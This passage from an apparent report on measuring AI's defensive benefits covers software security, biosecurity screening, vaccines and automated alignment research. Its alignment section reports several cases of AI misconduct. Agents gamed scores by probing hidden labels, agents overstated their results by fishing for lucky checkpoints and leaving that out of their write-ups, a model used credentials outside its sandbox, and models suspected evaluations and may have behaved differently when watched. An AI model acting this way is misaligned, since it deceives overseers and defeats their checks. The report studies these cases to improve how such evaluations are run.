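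| What happens | Attacks with the tool | Attacks without it | Apparent reduction | Actual reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 disappear | 30 | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Half move to hospitals without the tool | 30 | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| All move to hospitals without the tool | 30 | 70 | 40 | 0 |
| All 20 disappear, and attackers also drop five attacks on the other group | 30 | 45 | 15 | 25 |

When attackers move all 20 attacks, the tool looks twice as good as it would if the attacks had disappeared, even though the total number of attacks has not changed. In general, if the tool stops *S* attacks and a share *m* of them move to an equally large comparison group, the apparent reduction is *S*(1 + *m*) and the actual reduction is *S*(1 − *m*). Diffusion makes a good defence look worse than it is.

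Researchers can estimate *m* with a third group that attackers are unlikely to switch to, such as hospitals in a country where nobody has the tool. If attacks rise more on untreated hospitals in the country with the tool than on hospitals in the other country, displacement is a likely cause. Researchers should also count attacks on clinics and suppliers, because an attack that moves from a hospital to one of these would otherwise appear to have been prevented.

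### Organisations that patch late

A defensive programme can reduce total losses and still make some organisations worse off. Suppose a flaw affects two groups of 5,000 servers, and a successful attack campaign would cost each group $1 million. One group installs the fix immediately and the other never does. With *p* at 2.2% and *q* at 0.5%, on average the fix saves the first group $22,000 and costs the second $5,000.

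Murphy and Stone call companies in the second position "trailing-edge organizations". These companies rely on old software and have few security staff. In the UK survey Murphy and Stone cite, only 40% of businesses used two-factor authentication, and 19% had trained staff in cybersecurity in the previous year. Attackers have often left such companies alone, but Moody's analysts expect AI to make smaller and mid-sized companies more worthwhile targets.

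Late patching affects large companies as well as small ones, and Moody's considers organisations with large networks particularly exposed. Evaluators should therefore report results by patching speed as well as by company size. They should also include losses to customers whose data attackers steal, since companies rarely pay for all of these losses and so their accounts will understate the harm.

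### Whether to use a tool and whether to release it

A tool can be very useful to defenders even if the world would be safer without it. These illustrative annual losses, in millions of dollars, show how.

| | Attackers lack the tool | Attackers have the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders lack the tool | 100 | 180 |
| Defenders have the tool | 70 | 120 |

Once attackers have the tool, defenders save $60 million by using it too. That is their defensive uplift, and it is the relevant figure for a hospital deciding whether to buy it. But losses are still $20 million higher than if nobody had the tool. A developer that reports only the $60 million has not shown that releasing the tool was beneficial.

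The developer's decision also depends on what attackers could get elsewhere. If they would soon have an equally good model, withholding this one from everybody would lead to losses of $180 million rather than $100 million. The UK AI Security Institute, as cited by Moody's, estimates that openly downloadable models are four to seven months behind the best models in cyber ability, down from six to ten months. Giving defenders early access can keep losses at $70 million, but this may last only a few months.

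Evidence on how much attackers already gain from AI is mixed. AI played an operational role in only 8% of the threat reports Rapid7 tracked, although investigators can't always tell when an attacker has used it. Experts cited by Axios expect attackers to automate their work before defenders see gains from AI, leaving a gap during the next two to three years. Murphy and Stone describe an earlier theoretical result that could explain such a gap. When both sides invest little, attackers easily find flaws that defenders have missed, but when both invest heavily, defenders can find nearly all of them. The same tool could therefore help a well-funded software company but harm a town council with little to spend on security.

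### An illustrative balance

The following example applies the deductions to a programme that produces 1,000 fixes. It uses the earlier assumptions of 10,000 servers per flaw and a $2 million loss if attackers strike before anyone has patched. All the figures are invented.

| Item | Assumption | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Gross harm avoided | *p* = 2.2%, and 60% of servers install each fix in time | 26.9 |
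| Attacks that follow publication | *q* = 0.5%, and 10% of servers have the fix when the attack begins | −9.0 |
| Outages | One in 100,000 of the six million installations causes a $50,000 outage | −3.0 |
| Useless reports | 3,000 reports take five hours each, at $100 an hour | −1.5 |
| Displacement | Attackers move a fifth of the gross harm to other victims | −5.4 |
| **Net harm avoided** | | **8.0** |
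| Labour | Each installation takes $1 of staff time | −6.0 |
| **Net benefit after labour** | | **2.0** |

The net harm avoided is less than a third of the gross figure, and it depends heavily on *p* and *q*, which nobody has measured well. If *q* is 1% instead of 0.5%, the programme causes $1 million more harm than it prevents, even before counting labour. If *p* is three times as high, the net harm avoided rises to about $51 million.

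## Measuring AI's contribution to biosecurity

Software security programmes can look up which flaws attackers have used, but biosecurity programmes have far fewer events to count, because deliberate biological attacks are very rare and severe pandemics are usually decades apart. The steps from output to harm avoided are the same as in software security, but each kind of biosecurity work needs its own intermediate measure.

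| Work | Usual output count | Nearest useful intermediate measure | Harm at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak detection | Alerts raised, or articles scanned | Days gained before someone acts | Illness and deaths from cases that spread before the response |
| Screening of DNA orders | Sequences flagged | Share of dangerous test orders stopped, and share of all orders that pass through the screening | Deliberate or accidental release of a pathogen or toxin |
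| Vaccines and treatments | Candidate molecules designed | Days cut from the wait until people receive a working product | Deaths before protection arrives |

### Days gained before action

Cases grow roughly exponentially early in an outbreak. If they double every *D* days, acting *g* days earlier divides the number of cases at the moment of action by

2^(*g*/*D*)

If cases double every five days, responding 14 days earlier means there are about one-seventh as many cases when the response starts (2^2.8 ≈ 7.0), such as 100 instead of 700. The benefit depends heavily on the doubling time. The same 14 days would divide cases by 25 if they doubled every three days, and by 2.6 if they doubled every ten.

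The final total shows the same sevenfold difference only if the response works equally well in both cases. If the outbreak would have died out by itself, acting earlier prevents much less harm.

The measured time also runs until someone acts on the alert, not just until the alert arrives. Suppose an AI system raises an alert on day 10 and the existing system would have raised it on day 24. If the health ministry waits before acting for a laboratory result that arrives on day 30 either way, *g* is zero.

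Many health agencies now track these delays with the 7-1-7 target. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 metrics*, a study from Cambodia, defines the target as detecting an outbreak within seven days of its emergence, notifying the public health authority within one day, and completing seven early response actions within another seven days. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* covers 1,435 events in Thailand between January 2024 and June 2025. Of these, 85% met the detection target, 73% met the notification target and 83% met the response target, but only 50% met all three.

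Perfect detection would therefore raise Thailand's overall success rate to 65% at most. The other 35% of events missed the target for notification or response even though staff had detected them on time. The median delay before detection was already zero days, so AI could save time only in the slower cases. AI could help more with dangerous communicable diseases, where staff detected 71% of events on time and responded promptly to 99%. It may also help more in Liberia, since *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics* reports a median of six days to detection there and a maximum of 69.

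### How early AI systems raise alerts

How early an AI system's warning appears depends on which date an evaluator compares it with. EPIWATCH, an AI system that scans news and other public sources in many languages, found reports of children with severe hepatitis on April 6, 2022. That was nine days before the World Health Organization (WHO) first reported the illness, but six days after the first report of cases in Scotland, according to *Global Epidemiology of Outbreaks of Unknown Cause Identified by Open-Source Intelligence, 2020–2022* (Honeyman, Gurdasani and colleagues, 2025). In August 2022, EPIWATCH also found reports of a pneumonia cluster in Argentina about a week before the provincial health ministry notified the WHO. Doctors were already treating those patients, so the alert gained time only if it led somebody else to act.

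The number of outbreaks found is also a weak measure in biosecurity. EPIWATCH recorded 310 outbreaks of unknown cause in people and animals over three years, and Honeyman and colleagues found a later report of the cause for only about 14% of them. Among those, norovirus was the most common cause in people, and two outbreaks turned out to be carbon monoxide poisoning. It is hard to say how many of the outbreaks with no later report needed an early response.

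Other studies test systems on past data. *Combining digital data streams and epidemic networks for real time outbreak detection* (Lyu, Turcan and Wilder, 2025) tested a machine-learning system that looks for sharp rises in COVID-19 across US hospital regions. With the false-positive rate fixed at 5%, each of the three best data streams caught 80–95% of the rises within two weeks of their start. Moderately useful streams, such as doctor visits, caught 30–50%, and the weakest usually caught less than 20%.

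The three best data streams were hospital admissions, confirmed cases and medical claims. Lyu and colleagues had used the same three to define when a rise began, which probably inflated the results, although the pattern was similar when they used admissions alone. A bigger limitation is that these streams exist only for diseases doctors already recognise, so the system's performance on COVID-19 in 2021 is a poor guide to how soon it would detect a new pathogen.

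*EpiGuard* (2026) describes an AI agent that forecasts outbreaks and writes warning reports. Its evidence on timeliness is one retrospective case, in which the agent predicted a rise in cyclosporiasis, an intestinal infection, before the official notice. One success can't show how often the agent would raise false alarms. *Integrated Deep Learning Surveillance of Unknown Pathogens with Pandemic Potential* reports a correlation of 0.90 between predicted and actual pneumonia cases, but notes that this does not establish early warning. Predictions that always arrived a few days late could correlate almost as well.

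*Early Warning of Infectious Disease Outbreaks Using Social Media and Digital Data* finds that lead times of one to three weeks are common across studies of social media and other digital data. Systems that use only social media sometimes have the longest leads, but their precision varies widely. *Predicting pandemics, predicting people* cites a system combining several data sources that gave a median of 9.3 days' warning before official confirmation. If cases double every five days, officials who act on that alert instead of waiting for confirmation would face 3.6 times fewer cases.

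### False alarms and the work they create

That system caught 83.3% of outbreaks, and 76.9% of its alerts were genuine. Most systems with published figures do worse. *Effectiveness of dynamic epidemic intelligence networks for early detection and intervention* (Zhang, 2026) reviewed 34 studies and estimated that 36% of alerts were genuine (95% confidence interval 14% to 66%), or nearly two false alarms for each real one. Individual studies ranged from 6% to 95%, so the average is a poor guide to any particular system. The studies date from 2002 to 2022, before health agencies had today's language models.

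Much of this variation comes from how common the event is. *AI-based prediction of dengue incidence using climatic, environmental, and socio-demographic factors* describes a system that predicts which districts will have unusually many dengue cases a month later. It flagged 82% of the high-risk periods and raised no alert in 76% of the others, and 69% of its alerts were correct. Those figures imply that about 39% of all the periods were high-risk. If a system with the same accuracy looked for an event that occurs in 1% of periods, only about 3% of its alerts would be correct. Good results on seasonal dengue therefore don't show that a system would raise few false alarms about new pandemics.

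Searching more widely also takes staff time. Germany's public health institute, the Robert Koch Institute, uses an automated platform called EIOS to collect news and official reports about health threats abroad. *Design and implementation of an evaluation framework* (Martín-Sánchez, Esquevin and colleagues, 2026) studied two weeks of the institute's work in July 2023. The team reported 20 relevant threats and had found 16 of them through EIOS. It used 56 selected sources, which produced 1,138 articles. Searching more than 1,000 sources would have detected slightly more threats, slightly earlier, but would have produced 35,546 articles.

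AI may be most useful for reducing that reading load. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases* (2025) reports that the UK Health Security Agency uses language models to remove duplicate news reports and summarise the illness, place and time each one describes. If AI lets the same staff cover 30 times as many articles, the agency gets the small gain in timeliness at little extra cost. To check this, the agency would need to know how many real threats the models discard as well as how many articles they process.

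Wastewater sequencing, in which laboratories read the genetic material in sewage, can detect a virus before infected people see a doctor. AI mainly shortens the analysis, which is one of several delays. Suppose a city samples once a week, so the average delay before a new virus is sampled is 3.5 days. Transport and sequencing take another three days, and analysis takes two. Instant analysis would save two of the 8.5 days, while daily sampling would save three. AI could contribute much more if it recognised a dangerous new virus that the usual analysis would have missed.

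A health agency could measure days gained directly with a stepped-wedge trial across its districts, recording the date of each alert and of the first response. Common outbreaks, such as measles or food poisoning, would supply enough cases within a year or two. The agency would still have to assume that staff would respond as quickly to an alert about a disease they had never seen as to one about a familiar disease.

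### What a screening detection rate measures

In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues published a large test of DNA-order screening in *Science*. They used an open-source AI tool to design more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and ran them through four commercial screening systems, according to heise online's *Study*. Microsoft's *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025) reports that thousands of variants went undetected. The researchers then worked with screening providers to update their tools. In a second trial, the updated tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according to the engineering news site GlobalSpec.

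The update was an improvement, and the team deployed it, which brings the work closer to preventing harm than a benchmark score would. But the 97% detection rate covers only the most dangerous variants, while the "thousands" missed earlier came from the whole set, so we can't subtract one from the other to get the gain. The variants were also computer predictions, and GlobalSpec notes that it is unclear how the proteins would behave in reality, so some of the missed 3% might be harmless.

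The study also measures AI's contribution to defence indirectly. AI design tools created both the weakness and the test cases, while the improvement came from updated threat databases and adjusted software. AI contributed by revealing the weakness so that companies could repair it, and the value of that contribution depends on how soon someone else would have noticed the weakness.

A detection rate applies only to orders that pass through the updated software. Suppose companies with 80% of the market install the update. If dangerous orders were spread evenly across the market, the industry would stop about 78% of them (0.97 × 0.8). But an attacker who knows which companies don't screen can order from one of those, and the update won't stop that order.

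### Why detection rates do not give attacks prevented

To turn a detection rate into attacks prevented per year, an evaluator needs three more numbers:

attacks prevented = *n* × (*d*₁ − *d*₀) × *s* × (1 − *m*)

Here *n* is the number of malicious orders that reach a screening company each year, and *d*₀ and *d*₁ are the detection rates before and after the update. The variable *s* is the chance that an undetected order leads to a successful attack, and *m* is the share of refused attackers who succeed by another route.

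Suppose the update raises detection from 70% to 97%, *s* is 10% and *m* is a half. With one malicious order every ten years, the update prevents one attack every 740 years. With one malicious order every thousand years, it prevents one attack every 74,000 years. If an attack would kill a million people, this change in *n* alone reduces the expected number of lives saved from about 1,350 a year to about 14.

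Records of past attempts can't narrow *n* much. If a company has seen no malicious orders in 20 years, the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.15 a year (the 95% upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of years). Even that upper limit assumes the company would have recognised a malicious order. Flagged orders don't help much either, because most customers who order worrying sequences have a legitimate reason.

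Expert elicitation is one way to fill the gap. Specialists give low, middle and high estimates for quantities such as *n* and *s* and explain their reasoning. The organisers can also ask questions with known answers and give more weight to the specialists who do well on them. Decision-makers can then see the assumptions and check whether a decision would change within the plausible range. For example, if better screening is worth its cost even at the low estimate of *n*, the decision does not require agreement on *n*.

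However, elicitation does not create new evidence about attackers. Specialists who have read the same reports may share the same mistakes, and skill at answering questions with known answers may not carry over to predicting attacks that have never happened. The estimate can also depend on how the organisers combine the answers. If one expert puts the yearly chance of an attempt at 0.1% and another at 5%, the ordinary average is 2.6%, while the geometric mean is 0.7%.

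Test orders provide good evidence, but only about detection. A company's managers agree in advance to receive them, but the screening staff do not know which orders are tests, so the reviewers and customer checks are tested along with the software. If staff stop all 100 test orders, the true miss rate for orders of that kind is probably below 3%. Sending test orders to many companies would also show how much of the market is covered by screening.

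Evaluators cannot learn from test orders, however many they place, how often real attackers try or how many give up because they expect screening. They should therefore report the detection rate and market coverage as measurements, and the number of attacks prevented only as a conditional estimate, such as "one every 740 years if there is one attempt a decade".

### Why estimates of deaths averted by vaccines disagree

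Vaccines are easier to evaluate because the disease they prevent is visible. Yet researchers' estimates of how many deaths COVID-19 vaccines averted differ by a factor of six or more, which suggests that AI's contribution to the next vaccine will be hard to estimate.

*Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) modelled the epidemic in 185 countries and territories, excluding China. It fitted the model to each country's deaths to estimate how readily the virus was spreading over time, then ran the model again without vaccines. Comparing the two runs, it estimated that vaccination averted 14.4 million deaths between December 2020 and December 2021. The estimate rose to 19.8 million when the model was fitted to excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number.

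A study led by John Ioannidis of Stanford University estimated only 2.5 million deaths averted from 2020 to 2024, according to The Washington Times (2025). That is one death averted for every 5,400 doses, compared with one for every 385 in Watson and colleagues' lower estimate. Some of that difference is expected, because many later doses went to people who already had some immunity. But the longer period includes all of 2021, so it cannot explain the lower total, and the study's estimate for that year must also be far lower.

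A simplified formula shows where such a gap can come from. If *V* people are vaccinated, *x* is the share of them who would otherwise have caught the virus before gaining immunity, *f* is the share of infections that kill, and *e* is the vaccine's protection against death, then

deaths averted = *V* × *x* × *f* × *e*

The figures below are invented, with four billion people vaccinated.

| Assumptions | *x* | *f* | *e* | Deaths averted |
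|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 0.50% | 90% | 10.8 million |
| Infection is half as deadly | 60% | 0.25% | 90% | 5.4 million |
| Vaccines also protect less well | 60% | 0.25% | 60% | 3.6 million |
| People also avoid more infections | 40% | 0.25% | 60% | 2.4 million |

None of these changes is extreme, but together they reduce the estimate by more than three-quarters.

The estimate of deaths averted depends on the infection fatality rate because nobody counted every infection, and many countries did not record every death. Watson and colleagues assumed the same relationship between age and fatality in every country and found that higher fatality rates would raise their estimate. The choice of death data also changes the estimate. For low-income countries, their model gives about 20,000 deaths averted when fitted to reported deaths and 180,000 when fitted to excess deaths.

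Assumptions about vaccine protection differ partly because the studies cover different periods. The year Watson modeled ended as the Omicron variant was emerging, while Ioannidis's period includes several years of Omicron, when vaccines protected less well against infection. Watson's model also counts the protection that vaccinated people give to others. This indirect protection can't explain most of the gap, because direct protection alone accounts for 15.5 million of the 19.8 million deaths that Watson estimates vaccines prevented.

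The hardest assumption is about what people would have done without vaccines. Watson's model keeps the virus's underlying tendency to spread the same with and without vaccines. But many governments lifted restrictions because people were vaccinated. Without vaccines, they would probably have kept some restrictions, and frightened people would have stayed at home anyway. The model's no-vaccine run therefore includes a wave of deaths, some of which people might have avoided by severely disrupting their jobs, schooling and social lives. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that their result depends heavily on this assumption.

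The published uncertainty ranges do not cover these disagreements. The 95% range around the 14.4 million estimate is 13.7 to 15.9 million, which excludes both the 19.8 million from the same model and the 2.5 million from Ioannidis, because it reflects uncertainty within one set of assumptions. CIDRAP's *Global COVID vaccination saved 2.4 million lives in first 8 months* gives a third estimate, but it covers 141 countries and a shorter period, so it doesn't settle the matter. The evidence supports saying that vaccines saved millions of lives, but a single figure given without its assumptions looks more precise than it is.

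### Vaccines within 100 days, and AI's share of the gain

The 100 Days Mission is an international plan to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of recognising a new pandemic threat. *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19* (Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues, 2024) estimates what the plan would have achieved in the COVID-19 pandemic. In the model, vaccination starts on April 20, 2020, 232 days earlier than it actually began.

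| Scenario | Additional deaths averted by the end of 2021 |
|---|---|
| Earlier vaccines, with restrictions as they were | 8.33 million |
| Earlier vaccines, with restrictions lifted once enough people are vaccinated | 5.76 million |
| Earlier vaccines plus better manufacturing and health systems, with restrictions as they were | 11.01 million |

The second row is more realistic than the first, because governments would probably have reopened sooner. In that scenario, countries would also have spent an average of 70 fewer days under restrictions, a benefit that a count of deaths leaves out. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which launched the mission, funded the study, although the researchers report that they had full freedom in designing it.

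This model extends Watson's, so it shares much of its uncertainty. If vaccines saved 2.5 million lives instead of 19.8 million, and faster vaccines would have helped in the same proportion, the estimate of 8.33 million would fall to about one million.

Barnsley and colleagues did not estimate how much of the gain would come from AI, so their total should not appear in a claim about AI's benefits. AI's share is limited to the days it removes from the critical path, the sequence of steps that determines when vaccination can begin. In the first scenario, each of the 232 days gained saves an average of about 36,000 lives. If AI cuts vaccine design from ten days to two, clinical trials start eight days sooner, and nothing later causes a delay, AI's share could be about 3% of the gain, or 290,000 lives, but it would be zero if the trials had to wait for a factory to make the doses.

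AI's share could be much larger if it shortened the trials, for example by helping to identify signs in the blood that reliably show whether a vaccine works. It could also help by choosing a better first candidate, because a failed trial can delay a vaccine by months. But some of the gain depends on work that faster science cannot replace. Gregory Barnsley told the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine that the mission is "more than the scientific effort to develop vaccines faster". On present evidence, AI's share could be anywhere from zero to substantial, and any percentage would need to be supported by an account of which days AI saved.

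Vaccine developers could measure how much time an AI system saves by running matched projects with and without it and recording the date of every stage. They could randomly assign viruses to teams with the system and teams with only conventional software. The viruses should have no published vaccine, since the AI model may otherwise have learned the answer from the literature. Researchers could put both timelines into an epidemic model and compare the deaths under several assumptions about fatality and behaviour. This would give good estimates for design and laboratory testing, but it could not show how quickly regulators, factories and clinics would act in an emergency.

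## Measuring the value of automated alignment research

Vaccines prevent a disease that doctors can see, but the worst outcomes that alignment research is meant to prevent have never happened.

AI agents can now do much of this research. They read the literature, propose a way to train a model to behave better, write the code, run the experiment and write up the result. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*.

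| Step | What has to happen | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Result | An agent finds a method that improves a score | Whoever runs the experiment |
| Replicated and transferred result | The method works again, and on other data and models | Other researchers |
| Adopted change | A developer uses the method to train or monitor a released model | The developer |
| Less misbehaviour in use | The model acts against instructions less often than it would have without the method | The developer, in part |
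| Harm avoided | Losses are smaller, after subtracting any harm the method causes | Nobody directly |

### Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment

If AI systems become more capable than people, people will have to train them without always knowing which answers are right. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents a small version of this problem in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. A weak "teacher" model labels training examples, making some mistakes, and a stronger "student" model learns from those labels. The aim is for the student to do as well as if it had learned from correct labels.

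The score is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (achieved − weak baseline) / (strong ceiling − weak baseline)

The weak baseline is the teacher's accuracy, and the strong ceiling is the accuracy of the same student trained on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 70% has a PGR of 0.5.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Their best score for performance gap recovered (PGR) was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

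The agents had several advantages in this comparison. They worked for 800 hours in total, while two people working eight-hour days for a week would have had about 112. The agents could invent methods, while the people were tuning existing ones. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring an unlimited number of times, so part of the 0.97 may come from fitting the test.

Results on new data are better evidence. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about double the human baseline. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at coding.

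The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which could have been chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, so they apparently didn't try the method that scored 0.97. They suspect that their way of extracting the model's own judgements was too crude. The experiment provides no evidence that the agents' ideas made a released model safer, though one failed attempt doesn't show that those ideas are useless in production.

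### What the performance gap leaves out

Performance gap recovered (PGR) does not depend on the size of the gap, so recovering half of it scores 0.5 whether the gap is 20 points or two. When the gap is two points, a half-point measurement error changes the PGR by 0.25.

The formula also needs correct labels to calculate the ceiling. Researchers have these for school mathematics but would not have them for the questions that matter most, where no person can tell whether a more capable model is right. The agents' success therefore has to carry over to problems where nobody can calculate the score.

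An average also doesn't show which mistakes remain, so a student could recover 97% of the gap and still make its few errors on the most dangerous requests. A model that can recognise a good reply also will not necessarily give one.

Finally, a high PGR can come from reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing what the score was meant to measure. In the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct and ignored the teacher. In the coding task, an agent ran the programs to see which ones worked. Agents also worked out hidden labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries, but none of the researchers had predicted the tricks.

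### Agents on less tidy research

Weak-to-strong training suits automation unusually well because a computer can score every attempt. Agents have done worse on research that requires a new idea or a judgement about what counts as an answer.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which agents had to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had not seen. The technique improves a model's abilities rather than its alignment, but alignment research takes similar skills. Each agent had 3,000 hours of GPU time. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it slowed training, and at equal training time it achieved 15%. Claude Fable 5's method produced no real improvement.

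Both agents reported more success than they had achieved. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest results. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol omitted them from its own. A research manager who relied on the write-ups would have recorded two successes.

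In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had worked on each paper to review the results. One question was about how to control the personas that language models adopt. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 worth of model use for each question. They did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and produced two complete papers. The reviewers scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

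The agents had started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the original researchers', but dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak tests and presented the negative results as findings. When AI reviewers criticised a draft, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the experiment. Two papers are a small sample, and the expert reviewers knew that AI had written them. Still, a count of finished papers would have included both, though the experts considered neither worth publishing.

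Papers and scores are therefore task output, like a list of candidate software flaws. Measuring how much faster people produce them gives a better counterfactual but still does not measure harm avoided. In the pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR, a research organisation that tests AI capabilities, randomly assigned participants to work with Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. They had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

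A tool that makes experiments 1.8 times faster speeds up the whole project by less than that if other steps take time. If experiments take eight weeks of a 20-week project and safety testing and review take the other 12, the tool cuts the total to about 16.4 weeks. The tool would also help people who are making models more capable. AISI warns that faster AI research could outpace the development of safety measures, so an evaluator has to count any harm from more capable models arriving sooner against the benefit of quicker alignment work.

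### Fixing known kinds of misbehaviour

A later study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), came closer to measuring behaviour. Its agents tried to reduce ten known problems in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and leaks of private information. For each problem, they tried to raise the model's scores on three to five public benchmarks. The study measures improvement in the same way as PGR, except that the baseline is the model's score before the new training and the ceiling is a perfect score.

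Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. On deception they averaged 85%, compared with an average of 20% for ideas from six experienced researchers. But the agents' best method for deception was only 20% better than the best human idea.

The human researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not revise it after seeing results. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge biases it upwards. For example, if 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of three points, the highest score would be about eight points above the true value on average.

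Chen and colleagues therefore hid one benchmark for each problem from the agents. The top-ranked method beat the baseline model on the hidden benchmark for all ten problems. The researchers also used Petri, an open-source tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, and found improvement in almost every comparison. A separate monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), none of which became a reported result. The cheating was mostly repeated submission of the same method in the hope of a lucky score.

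This is good evidence that agents can find methods that reduce known problems in small models, but weaker evidence that people would not have found them. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods built on one published technique, so a human team with enough time could probably have done similar work. The agents may mainly have made the work faster and cheaper. They cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

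Chen and colleagues also tested a more realistic case. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result, which used only about 2,400 training examples, scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. However, Sonnet 5 had been optimizing for the Petri score, while the earlier experiments had reserved Petri for the final test, so the 65% may overstate how well its method works.

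### Crediting a method with a fall in misbehaviour

The best way to measure a method's effect is to train two copies of the same model, one with the method and one without, and keep everything else the same. Training is partly random, so the developer should repeat this several times. The developer can then compare the two versions on tests that the method's inventors did not choose.

The version without the method should still get the developer's usual alignment training. These invented rates show why.

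| Training | Tasks with misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| No alignment training | 10% |
| New method only | 4% |
| Usual alignment training only | 3% |
| Both | 2.8% |

The new method reduces misbehaviour by six percentage points compared with no alignment training, but by only 0.2 points when added to the usual training. The smaller figure is the uplift for a developer that already trains its models for alignment. The Opus 4.8 experiment compared the equivalents of the second and third rows, so it does not measure what Sonnet 5's data would add to Anthropic's own training. If the data replaced some of that training, the main benefit might be a lower cost.

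Later training can also undo an improvement. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is how developers commonly teach models to work as agents. The comparison should therefore use models that have finished all their training.

If both versions are safe enough to release, the developer can randomly assign real tasks to them. Real use provides far more cases than a trial of hospitals can. If misbehaviour occurs in one in 5,000 tasks without the method and one in 10,000 with it, the earlier sample-size formula gives about 235,000 tasks per version. A large developer could collect that many quickly, though tasks from the same user are not fully independent.

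The developer also has to notice the misbehaviour. Training can make a model better at avoiding detection rather than better behaved, particularly if it rewards low scores from the same monitor that is later used to count incidents. People should check a random sample of the tasks that the monitor passed, using the same procedure for both versions of the model.

With these rates, the developer can estimate ordinary losses. If agents carry out 10 million tasks a month and the method prevents one incident per 10,000 tasks, it prevents 1,000 incidents a month. At an average loss of $50 per incident, that saves $50,000 a month before subtracting costs, such as the value of useful tasks that the new version refuses to do.

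Comparing successive models provides much weaker evidence than comparing two versions of the same model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them from other systems. Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%.

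That is a large improvement on the test, but many things can change between two models, including their training data, their abilities and several alignment methods. Even if an AI agent had invented one of the new methods, we could not tell from the 36-point fall how much that method contributed. Anthropic could find out by retraining Mythos 5.2 without it. Doing the same with a smaller model would cost less, but the effect might differ.

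### Models that suspect a test

Models recognising the test could also explain part of such a fall. Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests AI systems for deception, warns that a model capable of deception could behave well in tests it recognises and differently in use.

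Let *w* be the share of test cases in which the model suspects a test, *r*ₛ its misbehaviour rate in those cases and *r*ᵤ its rate in the others. The measured rate is

*r* = *w* × *r*ₛ + (1 − *w*) × *r*ᵤ

In an invented example, an old model and a new one both misbehave in 20% of cases when they don't suspect a test, and never when they do. During evaluation, the old model suspects a test in 50% of cases and the new one in 96%, so the measured rate of misbehavior falls from 10% to 0.8%. If neither suspects a test in real use, both misbehave in 20% of cases there.

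The 96% figure alone does not show that Mythos 5.2's good behaviour was an act. A model can mention that it may be in a test and still behave as it would anyway. It might even behave worse if it concludes that the files it is deleting are fake. Researchers can compare cases where models say they suspect a test with cases where they don't, but those cases may differ in other ways, and a model can recognise a test without saying so.

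A better approach is to change how much the model suspects it is being tested. AISI has built a tool on top of Petri that makes test environments look more like real deployment. Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can also suppress its suspicion directly during a test. Apollo Research recommends giving outside evaluators this access, because a written chain of reasoning may not reveal everything. If the model misbehaves more often under either method, the original score was too favourable. Adjusting the model's internal workings may have other effects on it, so the two methods would be more convincing if they agreed than either would be alone.

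Evaluators of a new training method should check whether it changes how often the model recognises that it is being evaluated, as well as how the model behaves. Chen and colleagues did this in the Opus 4.8 experiment, rejecting any training data that made the model more likely to recognise evaluations or to refuse harmless requests.

### When there are no incidents to count

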